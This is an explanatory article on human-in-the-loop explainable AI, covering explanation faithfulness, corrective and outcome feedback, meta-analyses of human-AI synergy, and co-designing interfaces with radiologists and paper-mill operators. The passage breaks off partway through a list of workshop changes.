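# Bringing experts into AI decisions through co-designed explanations and interactive feedback

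## The parts of a human-in-the-loop explanation system

A human-in-the-loop explanation system is an AI system that gives an expert an output, shows part of the reason for it, and accepts the expert's response. The expert knows the subject of the decision, such as medicine, lending or factory inspection, but often knows little about machine learning. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person reviews, decides or corrects while the system is being built or used. An explanation, in this field, is any information about why a model gave a particular output or how the model works in general.

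In an invented example, a hospital runs a model on its chest X-rays. For one patient, the model outputs "pneumonia" with a score of 0.87, and the screen shows the X-ray with a patch of the lower right lung highlighted in red. The radiologist recognises the patch as an old scar and reports no pneumonia. She then outlines the scar and marks it "not relevant".

The model here is the trained program that turns pixels into a score. The red patch is the explanation, and the interface is the screen that shows it to the radiologist, together with the tool she draws with. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) define three formal terms: the explanandum is the thing to explain, usually the model; the explanator is the component that produces the explanation; and the explainee is whoever receives it. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio,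 Esposito and colleagues, 2025) separates the explanation from the interface, which is useful because the same scores could reach the radiologist as a colour overlay, a box or a sentence. The review found that developers often leave the presentation until late.

The remaining part is the feedback channel, which carries the outline around the scar back to the model. Much explainable AI lacks this channel, so people can inspect the model but not control it, as Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. If the hospital's software discards the outline, the radiologist has still protected this patient, but the model will probably mark the next patient's scar too.

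### Three ways an expert takes part

The radiologist could have been involved with this system at three points. A year earlier, she might have helped the developers decide what the model should look for and how the screen should work. This is co-design, in which future users help set a system's aims and shape its prototypes. On the day, she makes a decision with the model's advice, which she can accept, amend or reject. When she outlines the scar, she gives corrective feedback, which is information from the expert that can change how the model treats later films.

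Co-design and correction come from different traditions. Participatory design, whose methods overlap with those of co-design, grew out of projects in the 1970s between Scandinavian researchers and trade unions, which feared that computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, *Participatory AI*, 2025). Interactive machine learning came later, from computer science. Fails and Olsen introduced the term to human-computer interaction research in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which described a cycle of training, viewing and correcting. In their program Crayons, a user painted strokes on an image to mark foreground and background, saw the new segmentation after each stroke, and painted again where it was wrong. Crayons did not show users the reasons for its errors. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues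 proposed that the system should explain its predictions to users and that users should explain their corrections to the system. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built and tested such a system, EluciDebug, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). EluciDebug sorted messages into folders, displayed the words behind each prediction, and let the user raise or lower the weight of each word. It improved participants' understanding of the system by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a conventional learning system. Other researchers later extended the idea from word counts to neural networks.

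A system can succeed with one of these roles and fail with another. In the medical experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations with the model's advice reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on diseased and on healthy films) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw the advice alone. The explanations improved the radiologists' decisions, but the result doesn't show whether the same radiologists could have improved the model with a drawing tool.

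A good correction tool doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants checked a simulated object detector. Some only marked each detection as right or wrong, while others also adjusted the boxes around the objects. Those who adjusted boxes judged the system less accurate and trusted it less, although its true accuracy never changed. Across the experiments with objectively correct answers, giving feedback lowered trust whether or not the system improved in response. The effect disappeared in a more subjective task, choosing the words that best identified a text's topic. Reading an X-ray for pneumonia looks more like the object task because it has a correct answer. A hospital might therefore improve its model with radiologists' corrections, only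 to find that those radiologists now discount its advice. The experiments did not test radiologists, so this would be worth studying.

Co-design is the hardest of the three parts to judge from outside because the term covers so many practices. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues analysed published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners, and found that how much say participants get varies enormously. Elmqvist and colleagues summarise that work as showing that most participation comes after developers have settled the core of the system. A radiologist who joins at that stage can improve the interface but can do little about a model already trained on the wrong labels.

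### Kinds of explanation

What the radiologist is able to check, and what she is able to correct, depends on the form of the explanation. There are six main kinds:

- A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output; on an image it is a saliency map, such as the red patch on the lung.
- A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the output, for instance the same chest with the haze in the lower lung cleared, which the model would label normal.
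- An explanation by similar cases puts earlier films beside this one, for instance three patients with pneumonia whose X-rays the model treats as close matches.
- A concept explanation lists findings that doctors have names for, such as "area of opacity: yes" and "enlarged heart: no".
- A rule gives the condition for the output, for instance "if there is an opacity in one lobe and the heart is of normal size, then pneumonia".
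- A written rationale is a passage of text that walks through the film and arrives at the diagnosis.

No single type of explanation suits every finding. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) includes saliency maps for a pneumonia model with a test accuracy of 82%. The maps highlight particular areas on an X-ray with pneumonia, but most of the chest on a clearly normal one, because no particular area shows that a chest is healthy. To make counterfactual images, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, compress each X-ray into a list of numbers, find the direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a clinical feature, shift the X-ray along it, and rebuild the image with the feature exaggerated or reduced. This works well for an enlarged heart but less well for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a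 lung, because the rebuilt image loses small details. A system can avoid this problem by searching instead for the most similar existing case that gets a different prediction.

Someone has to define and label the concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, which computes its decision from the concepts alone, every training image needs concept labels as well as a diagnosis. Large datasets with both are scarce. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a way to get concept labels from existing radiology reports, using lists in which radiologists match phrases to concepts.

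Explanations of these kinds also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model labelled this film "pneumonia", and a global explanation covers the logic of the whole model. The radiologist needs a local explanation for the patient in front of her. The committee deciding whether the hospital should use the model needs a global one, and so does an expert who wants to edit the model's general behaviour. Saliency maps are local. Rules are usually global, though a short rule can also approximate the model's behaviour around a single case. Similar cases can be local or global. One typical pneumonia film shown next to today's patient's film explains today's output, while the full set of typical films for every diagnosis would describe the model as a whole.

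### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model relied on a small label in the corner of the X-ray rather than on the scar. The portable machine that technicians use to X-ray the sickest patients in bed prints this label, and the model learned during training to associate it with pneumonia. The label is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a valid reason for it. The red patch on the lung would then misrepresent what the model used, and the radiologist's outline would correct an error the model had not made.

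In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process that led the model to its output. In this example, a faithful map of the hospital's model would colour the corner of the film. A radiologist would want to see that map because it would look absurd to her.

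People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people knew the reasoning well enough to check, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Such a system might be good enough for an expert who only makes decisions, but it would be useless to one who corrects the model through its explanations.

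The usual way to test whether a saliency map is faithful is to hide the region it highlights and check that the output changes more than when another region is hidden. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of up to 256 squares, greyed out one square at a time, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. They then compared the resulting map of influence with heatmaps of the model's attention, the internal weights often shown to doctors as an explanation. The correlation was slightly negative for three versions of Google's MedGemma (−0.05 to −0.17) and for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL (−0.12). A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was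 hardly any influence to map.

These correlations are weak, and on a second set of X-rays the MedGemma figures were slightly above zero. The heatmaps therefore probably carried almost no information about what drove the answers, rather than pointing to the wrong places. Not all X-ray heatmaps fail, since those from two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed tests of whether they fell on the areas that radiologists had marked. But these tests are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap of a bad model should differ from the radiologists' markings.

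Written rationales raise the same problem, but it is harder to notice because fluent text reads like reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that learned to write step-by-step readings in two stages, first from examples of expert-style reasoning and then through rewards for correctly listing abnormalities. Such a reward checks the findings but not whether the written steps produced them. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text can form a valid argument for an answer and still leave out factors that affected it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive text can hide a model's reliance on spurious cues. Here too, the remedy is to change the model's input and see how it responds. The tests in *CheXthought* (2026) ask a model to interpret an X-ray without supplying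 one, or black out the diseased region and count how often the model still reports the disease.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task and type of input than to look for one that is always faithful. They also advise testing explanations from models that are supposed to be understandable by design, such as rule lists or sets of concepts, in the same way as heatmaps.

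### Corrective feedback and outcome feedback

"Feedback" has two meanings in this literature. Corrective feedback goes from the expert to the model, as when the radiologist outlines the scar. Outcome feedback tells the expert what the right answer turned out to be. The radiologist receives it when someone tells her that a CT scan two days later showed the patient did have pneumonia, behind the heart, where she had not looked and which the red patch did not cover.

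Corrective feedback can be a new label, a marked region or an edited rule, and people tend to want to give more than labels. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Stumpf and colleagues in which people saw paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and could respond however they liked. They gave about 500 pieces of feedback, of many types besides labels. Richer feedback can also correct errors that relabeling can't. For example, a model might correctly diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray but base the diagnosis on the marker in the corner of the film. Because the diagnosis is already right, the expert has to correct the explanation instead, which is the idea behind explanatory interactive learning. Developers can build such corrections into a model by adding or changing training examples, by penalizing departures from the corrections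 during retraining, or, in simple models such as EluciDebug's, by setting the weights directly.

A correction is an expert's opinion and may be wrong. In the version of the case with the CT scan, the radiologist mistakenly corrected the model to "no pneumonia", and neither she nor the model could have detected the mistake without the scan. Outcome feedback lets an expert learn when her judgement is better or worse than the model's, so she can avoid overreliance (accepting the model's advice when it is wrong).

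*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the right answers, in any condition. It compared synergy, the amount by which a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone, measured in standard deviations. Synergy was −0.31 when participants saw explanations without outcome feedback and 0.30 when they had both, though the range of uncertainty around the second figure ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied outcome feedback alone, so other differences between them could account for some of the gap.

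Outcome feedback also has to be timely and accurate to be useful, and in medicine it is often neither. Most patients with a doubtful X-ray never get a CT scan. Some take antibiotics and recover, and the radiologist never learns whether they had pneumonia.

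## Deciding whether experts and explanations will improve the decisions

A hospital with an accurate pneumonia model can use its diagnoses unreviewed or pay a radiologist to check each one. Her review improves the diagnoses only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, leaving aside any later benefit from retraining the model.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is right about 88% of patients. The radiologist sees its answers, corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct answers. Among 1,000 patients the model makes 120 errors, of which she corrects 48. It also gives 880 correct answers, of which she spoils 44. Together they are right about 884 patients:

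0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.836 + 0.048 = 0.884, or 88.4%

Her review adds a net four correct diagnoses per thousand patients. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *v* the share of its correct answers that she overturns. Her review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × *v*, so *v* must be below *c* × (1 − *a*) / *a*. Here that limit is 0.40 × 0.12 / 0.88, or about 5.5%. If she overturned 6% of the correct answers instead of 5%, accuracy would drop to 87.5%, which is lower than the model's 88% without her.

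The limit tightens quickly as the model improves. The table keeps the radiologist's correction rate at 40% and changes only the model.

| Model's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 patients | Errors she corrects | Break-even overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 17.1% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10.0% |
| 88% | 120 | 48 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |

With the 98% model she can gain at most eight correct diagnoses per thousand, and she loses that gain if she overturns about one in 120 correct answers. Even eight is probably too high, because a very good model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that fears a missed pneumonia much more than an unnecessary course of antibiotics could tolerate more overturned answers, provided most of them changed from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

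The hospital cannot tell whether the radiologist is helping by counting how often she disagrees with the model. In the example, she departs from its answer for 92 patients in 1,000. The final accuracy would be 97.2% if the model were wrong about all 92, and 78.8% if it were right about all 92. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which people follow a model two-thirds of the time and the model is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

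Synergy requires the expert and model together to beat both the model and the expert working alone. If the radiologist is right about 80% of patients without the model, the pair's 88.4% is synergy, but if she is right about 90%, the model is making her worse. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive formal conditions for synergy based on whether the unaided person, the AI and the final decision were right in each case. Synergy depends on each side being able to correct the other's errors. The paper also cites an earlier proof that a rule for combining two opinions cannot generally achieve synergy if it uses only their overall accuracies, so someone has to judge which opinion to trust in each case.

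Campagner and colleagues then applied their framework to seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which clinicians can lose the habit of correcting an AI that has a large advantage over them. In the calculation, *c* may fall as *a* rises, so the table's fixed 40% would be too optimistic for the strongest models.

### How people and AI perform together on average

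Experiments on human–AI decisions measure performance in different units, such as percentage correct or dollars of error. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it has to convert them to a common scale. The usual scale is the standardised difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If unaided doctors averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 would mean that aided doctors averaged 80%. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

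Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the measures the researchers chose, leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

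The average conceals a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, working together produced synergy of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both results with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
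| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since people who can barely detect a fake review have little basis for correcting a program that detects most of them. The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options, such as a diagnosis, and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or drawing, although that gain was not statistically significant.

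Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 differences from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 differences from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies agree, so the lack of synergy is unlikely to be limited to weak models.

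Synergy is not always the right standard. If the law requires a radiologist to sign every report, the hospital cannot let the model work alone, so the relevant comparison is between the radiologist working with AI and working without it. By that measure, AI usually helps. Whether she should see explanations along with the model's answers remains an open question.

### What explanations add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, separates the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI advice itself. All the studies used classification tasks, with different participants in each condition. People who received advice with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who received advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval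 0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about five points over no support and by less than one point over advice alone.

Even that small estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants removed after the experiment began. The apparent benefit of explanations over plain advice was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer statistically significant. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had also estimated 0.07, from nine articles, but with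 much more uncertainty.

Changing the type of explanation doesn't appear to improve the average effect. In Haag's analysis, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were well within chance. But an average near zero can include explanations that help a lot and others that do harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Radiologists in the lung-lesion experiment gained almost five points of accuracy from explanations, which is consistent with this variation, but a hospital can't assume that its own radiologists would gain as much.

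Vaccaro and colleagues report in their 2026 analysis that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI provided explanations. This is weaker evidence about the value of explanations than Haag's comparison. Haag compared people who worked on the same task within the same study, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better models.

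Outcome feedback may help explain why the results vary so much. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of the 74 papers, experiments with explanations showed negative synergy when participants never learned the right answers (−0.31) and tended towards positive synergy when they did (0.30), though only the negative figure was clearly different from zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They interpret this to mean that an explanation becomes useful once people can find out which explanations accompany wrong answers. For instance, a radiologist might notice that the model is usually wrong when the red patch sits on an old scar, but only if someone tells her how those cases turned out.

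This is a correlation between features of studies, and few of those studies gave any outcome feedback. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 of the 370 differences. Berger and colleagues added other known influences, such as the type of task, to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change. Several influences acting together could still explain the pattern.

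### What the experiments can show

The typical experiment in this literature gave people little chance to become good at using AI. According to Berger and colleagues, it was a single session with no practice, a median of 30 cases and no feedback on which answers were right. A radiologist who works with the same model for a year has much more opportunity to learn how to use it.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object more fundamentally that many participants could not have worked out the best answer even by reasoning perfectly. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in every condition, and 3 more did so in some conditions.

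They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see a flight's details and a program's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and they lose 50 cents for each wrong choice. They know that the program is 80% accurate overall but not how common delays are, and the confidence score on the screen does not give the probability that a particular prediction is right. One group also sees explanations and follows wrong predictions more often than the other. The researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But even a perfectly rational participant could not have calculated when to reject a prediction, so some decisions to follow wrong predictions may have been reasonable given what participants knew, and the experiment has no standard for calling them mistakes.

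Hullman and colleagues argue that if participants draw on what they already know about flights, the experiment also tests whether those prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. This objection is weaker for radiologists reading real films than for members of the public guessing at flight delays, because the hospital pays radiologists for their prior knowledge. Radiologists would still need to know how accurate the model is on patients like theirs.

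The objection applies to only part of the evidence. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that people with AI were more accurate than people without it. The finding that people with AI did worse on average than the better of either people or AI alone also holds for the conditions that researchers tested. But these experiments often can't establish that the losses came from bias or carelessness, or that they would persist among people who had better information.

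Researchers can also calculate how much synergy an experiment allowed. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who chooses, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, even this ideal decision-maker barely improved on the AI alone, so participants could have achieved almost no synergy, whatever the researchers showed them.

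An experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from the admission test for US law schools, left much more room for improvement. Participants achieved synergy but remained far below the ideal. Guo and colleagues compared them with an ideal chooser who accepted the AI's advice equally often, and showed that most of the shortfall came from accepting it on the wrong questions. Participants also accepted advice somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. They needed help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which general warnings to trust it less would not have provided.

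The law-test experiment is also one of the few that gave outcome feedback. Its designers deliberately set the AI's accuracy close to the participants', which makes synergy easier to achieve, and participants achieved it with and without explanations. Some of the apparent benefit of combining explanations with feedback could therefore come from this similarity in accuracy.

### Conditions that favour a loop

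The case for involving experts is strongest when they have information that the model lacks. A radiologist may know that the patient had surgery last month, while the model has only the film. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this from past cases. An analyst predicts the true outcome from the model's output alone, then from the model's output and the expert's judgement together. If the second prediction is better, the expert's judgement contains useful information that the model's output does not.

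They tried this on chest X-rays, using two blood tests for heart problems as the true outcome. Adding radiologists' written reports improved the predictions of all five image models tested, and adding any of the models improved on the reports alone. This shows how much an ideal combination of the two could extract, which is more than a busy radiologist would. A hospital can still run this check easily before it builds anything, because it needs only old reports, model outputs and known outcomes.

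Guo and colleagues also tested the idea on 421 people who estimated house prices. Two AI models were about equally accurate, but one used two features of the houses whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. That model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. The reduction grew to 6.9 points when the explanation highlighted where the model could add to human judgement. Ordinary feature attributions gave a reduction of 5.9 points, no better than no explanation. The researchers had built the information gap into the task, so real gaps may be harder to exploit.

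The experts and the model must also make different errors. In the earlier example, the model is right for 88% of patients and the radiologist, on her own, is right for 80%. If their errors are independent, the model is wrong and she is right for 9.6% of patients (0.12 × 0.80). If she struggles with the same films as the model, that figure could be zero, even with both accuracies unchanged. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when their errors are negatively correlated, so that one side tends to do well where the other does badly, a decision-maker can use strategies that guarantee a better expected result.

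Overlap does further harm if people mistake it for confirmation. When the radiologist and the model both respond to the same shadow, their agreement is hardly more convincing than one opinion, but she may treat it as two independent opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, known as correlation neglect. In this framework, a very strong AI does better without people. If the overlap is small, any AI below that level produces synergy. If the overlap is larger, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse on balance, so synergy is possible only in a middle range of AI ability. That range narrows as the overlap grows and eventually disappears.

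When people and an AI make different errors, combining their answers can improve accuracy, but that gain may be hard to achieve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Always choosing the right answer in those cases would have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, but choosing between the answers by confidence raised it only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it gave little indication of when to ask a person.

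The same researchers then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, similarly found from 35,613 judgements by 416 people that they corrected the AI's errors less often with AI assistance, even when their overall accuracy rose. Neither study tested specialists in their own field, who should have more to contribute than online participants. But both suggest that a hospital should measure how many of the model's errors its radiologists correct,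 because that number could fall even as their overall accuracy rises.

Finally, experts need to learn how their decisions turned out. In the three experiments for which they had case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards the AI's answers over time when it was the better judge, but only if the task offered informative signals about when to rely on it. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Where outcomes are slow or rare, as with pneumonia, experts could gain some of the missing experience by practising on past cases with known answers. Hullman and colleagues recommend this kind of training for participants in experiments, and a hospital could do the same with old films for which a CT scan later settled the diagnosis.

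## Designing the interface with the experts who will use it

If the hospital finds that its radiologists have something to add to the pneumonia model, it still has to decide what appears on their screen, when an explanation appears and how they can respond to it. Asking the radiologists often doesn't settle these questions. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, ran workshops with 14 designers of medical AI interfaces. One designer had worked with clinicians who asked to see the evidence for and against an AI's decisions. He showed them feature attributions, but they told him they preferred evidence from published research. Another said clinicians struggle to name the information they want because they may not know it themselves. Co-design helps by giving experts cases, sketches and prototypes to react to.

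### A step-by-step procedure

The methods of several published projects fit together in the following order.

| Step | Method | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe the present decision | Watching people at work and interviewing them there | Experts, the colleagues they hand work to, a designer | A map of the decision: what information people use, in what order, and how much time they have |
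| 2. Find the moments when an explanation is wanted | Interviews about specific past cases | Junior and senior experts, a designer | A list of those moments, with the expert's question at each |
| 3. Sketch the interface | Workshop with paper mock-ups | Small groups of experts, designers, a developer who knows what the model can supply | Sketches, and reasons for keeping or dropping each feature |
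| 4. Test it on real cases, including model errors | Think-aloud sessions, in which experts say what they are thinking as they use a prototype | Experts who did not help design it, an observer | A list of misreadings and delays, and of model errors caught and missed |
| 5. Revise | Changing the prototype and testing it again | Designers, developers, experts | A new version |
| 6. Record refused requests | A written log | The project's leaders and the experts who made the requests | Each request, the decision and the reason |

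Design starts with observation because people describing their own work tend to leave out what they do without thinking. Observation also shows how much the work differs between places. *Towards clinically useful AI* describes a field study at nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya, where researchers studied the difficulties of chest X-ray work before imagining AI tools for it. For *It depends* (2024), researchers tried three versions of a prototype in radiology settings in the same two countries to explore how to configure it for each site. It also helps to ask about past failures. For *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (2025), Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues interviewed five operators in a paper mill's control room, and part of each interview covered an earlier, unsuccessful AI interface.

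The second step matters because experts don't want an explanation for everything. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. One nurse said that advice on allocating beds needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which staff might confuse with chronic lung disease.

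Designers often bring rough mock-ups, called design probes, to the sketching workshop, mainly to provoke a reaction. The probes speed up the discussion but also narrow it, since people tend to choose among the ideas in front of them. Hashmati and colleagues recommend first holding a separate session in which experts come up with their own ideas.

A prototype test can easily leave out the model's errors. Rahman and colleagues showed participants only cases in which the alert was right. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested a static mock-up of an interface with 16 people who provide HIV care at a clinic in South Carolina. The participants knew that the risk levels on the screen were illustrations, not the model's predictions for those patients. Neither study could show whether clinicians would notice a wrong prediction. For the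 pneumonia model, the test set should include the film with the old scar and the film with pneumonia hidden behind the heart.

Even a mock-up can reveal faults that are easy to fix. The HIV interface plotted test results against numbered visits, and some clinicians couldn't tell when a test was done, so they asked for months and years instead. One also wanted to see the date of any note about a patient's drug use, because a note from 2020 might no longer be true.

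Other requests would require changes to the model and its data. The HIV clinicians wanted the model to take account of housing, insurance and family support, which they used in their own predictions. Many medical databases lack this information, so the developers would have to collect it and retrain the model, or refuse the request. If they refuse, they could at least record in writing that the risk score leaves out housing, so that later users know.

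### What changed when experts took part

The paper-mill project is the clearest example of how experts can change a design. The mill uses the Kraft process, in which heat and chemicals remove lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together. Operators try to keep the kappa number, a measure of the remaining lignin, at the right level. Their adjustments take hours to have an effect, so they need to act early. The model forecasts the kappa number 90 minutes ahead, and the researchers wanted operators to correct the model as they worked.

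After the five interviews, Hashmati and colleagues held three workshop sessions, each with two operators and two designers. The designers brought printed mock-ups of ways to give feedback. In the mock-ups, operators could rate a forecast, draw their own forecast and select the sensors behind it, or earn points on a scoreboard. The designers invited the operators to change the mock-ups and finally to discard whatever they thought unnecessary.

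The operators doubted that they would keep rating forecasts. One objected that "this type of feedback is only useful for the AI." During the first session they came up with an interactive graph instead. An operator who knows that the incoming wood chips are wetter than usual can drag "moisture" onto the graph, and the forecast changes accordingly. If kappa now looks likely to drift, the operator can add an adjustment to the cooking in the same way and see whether it would correct the drift. The operator gets a planning tool, and the developers get a label for what was happening in the mill at that moment, which most of their training data lacks.

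Operators were less receptive to scoreboards, although earlier research in other settings had found that game-like features increase the use of new technology. In the workshops, they rejected competition because they were all working towards the same goal, but they accepted a collaborative version. Three operators who had not taken part before then tried a clickable prototype from their control room. They doubted that points belonged in a serious tool, but liked statistics showing how their feedback had improved the model. The final design has no scoreboard. It offers a quick choice between "higher than expected", "lower than expected" and "as expected", with optional text, and keeps past comments visible so that operators can learn from each other.

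An operator may add moisture to the graph because the chips are wet or only to see what would happen if they were. The software has to store these two kinds of entries separately before anyone trains a model on the graph, or the model will learn from events that never occurred. Sheng and colleagues point out that such "what-if" tools are also difficult because many measurements change together. A doctor who raises a patient's blood pressure on the screen but leaves the heart rate unchanged may get a misleading prediction, and wet wood chips probably affect more than one sensor too.

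In an early medical example, published in 2023, Panigutti and colleagues built, tested and redesigned an explanation interface for clinical decision support. Fouad, Hakobyan and colleagues report in *CHERIE* that healthcare providers, who completed tasks and questionnaires in the project's online experiment, asked for explanations that dealt with uncertainty in the AI's advice. Rahman and colleagues cite the project as finding that the interface helped novices avoid mistakes. These results describe the prototype before it was redesigned.

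Fouad and colleagues, at Aston University in England, involved more groups of people. They began with a literature review and focus groups of healthcare professionals, AI experts and interface researchers, which produced 14 requirements. They then mapped the radiologist's task, from selecting a patient to writing the report, and sketched screens for it. In March 2024 they held a one-day workshop with 30 people. About a third worked in healthcare, and the rest were scientists from fields such as AI and interface design. Four mixed groups criticised the sketches and drew their own on paper.

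The workshop produced several specific changes:

- Show the original X-ray before the AI's result, so that the result does not bias the reading.
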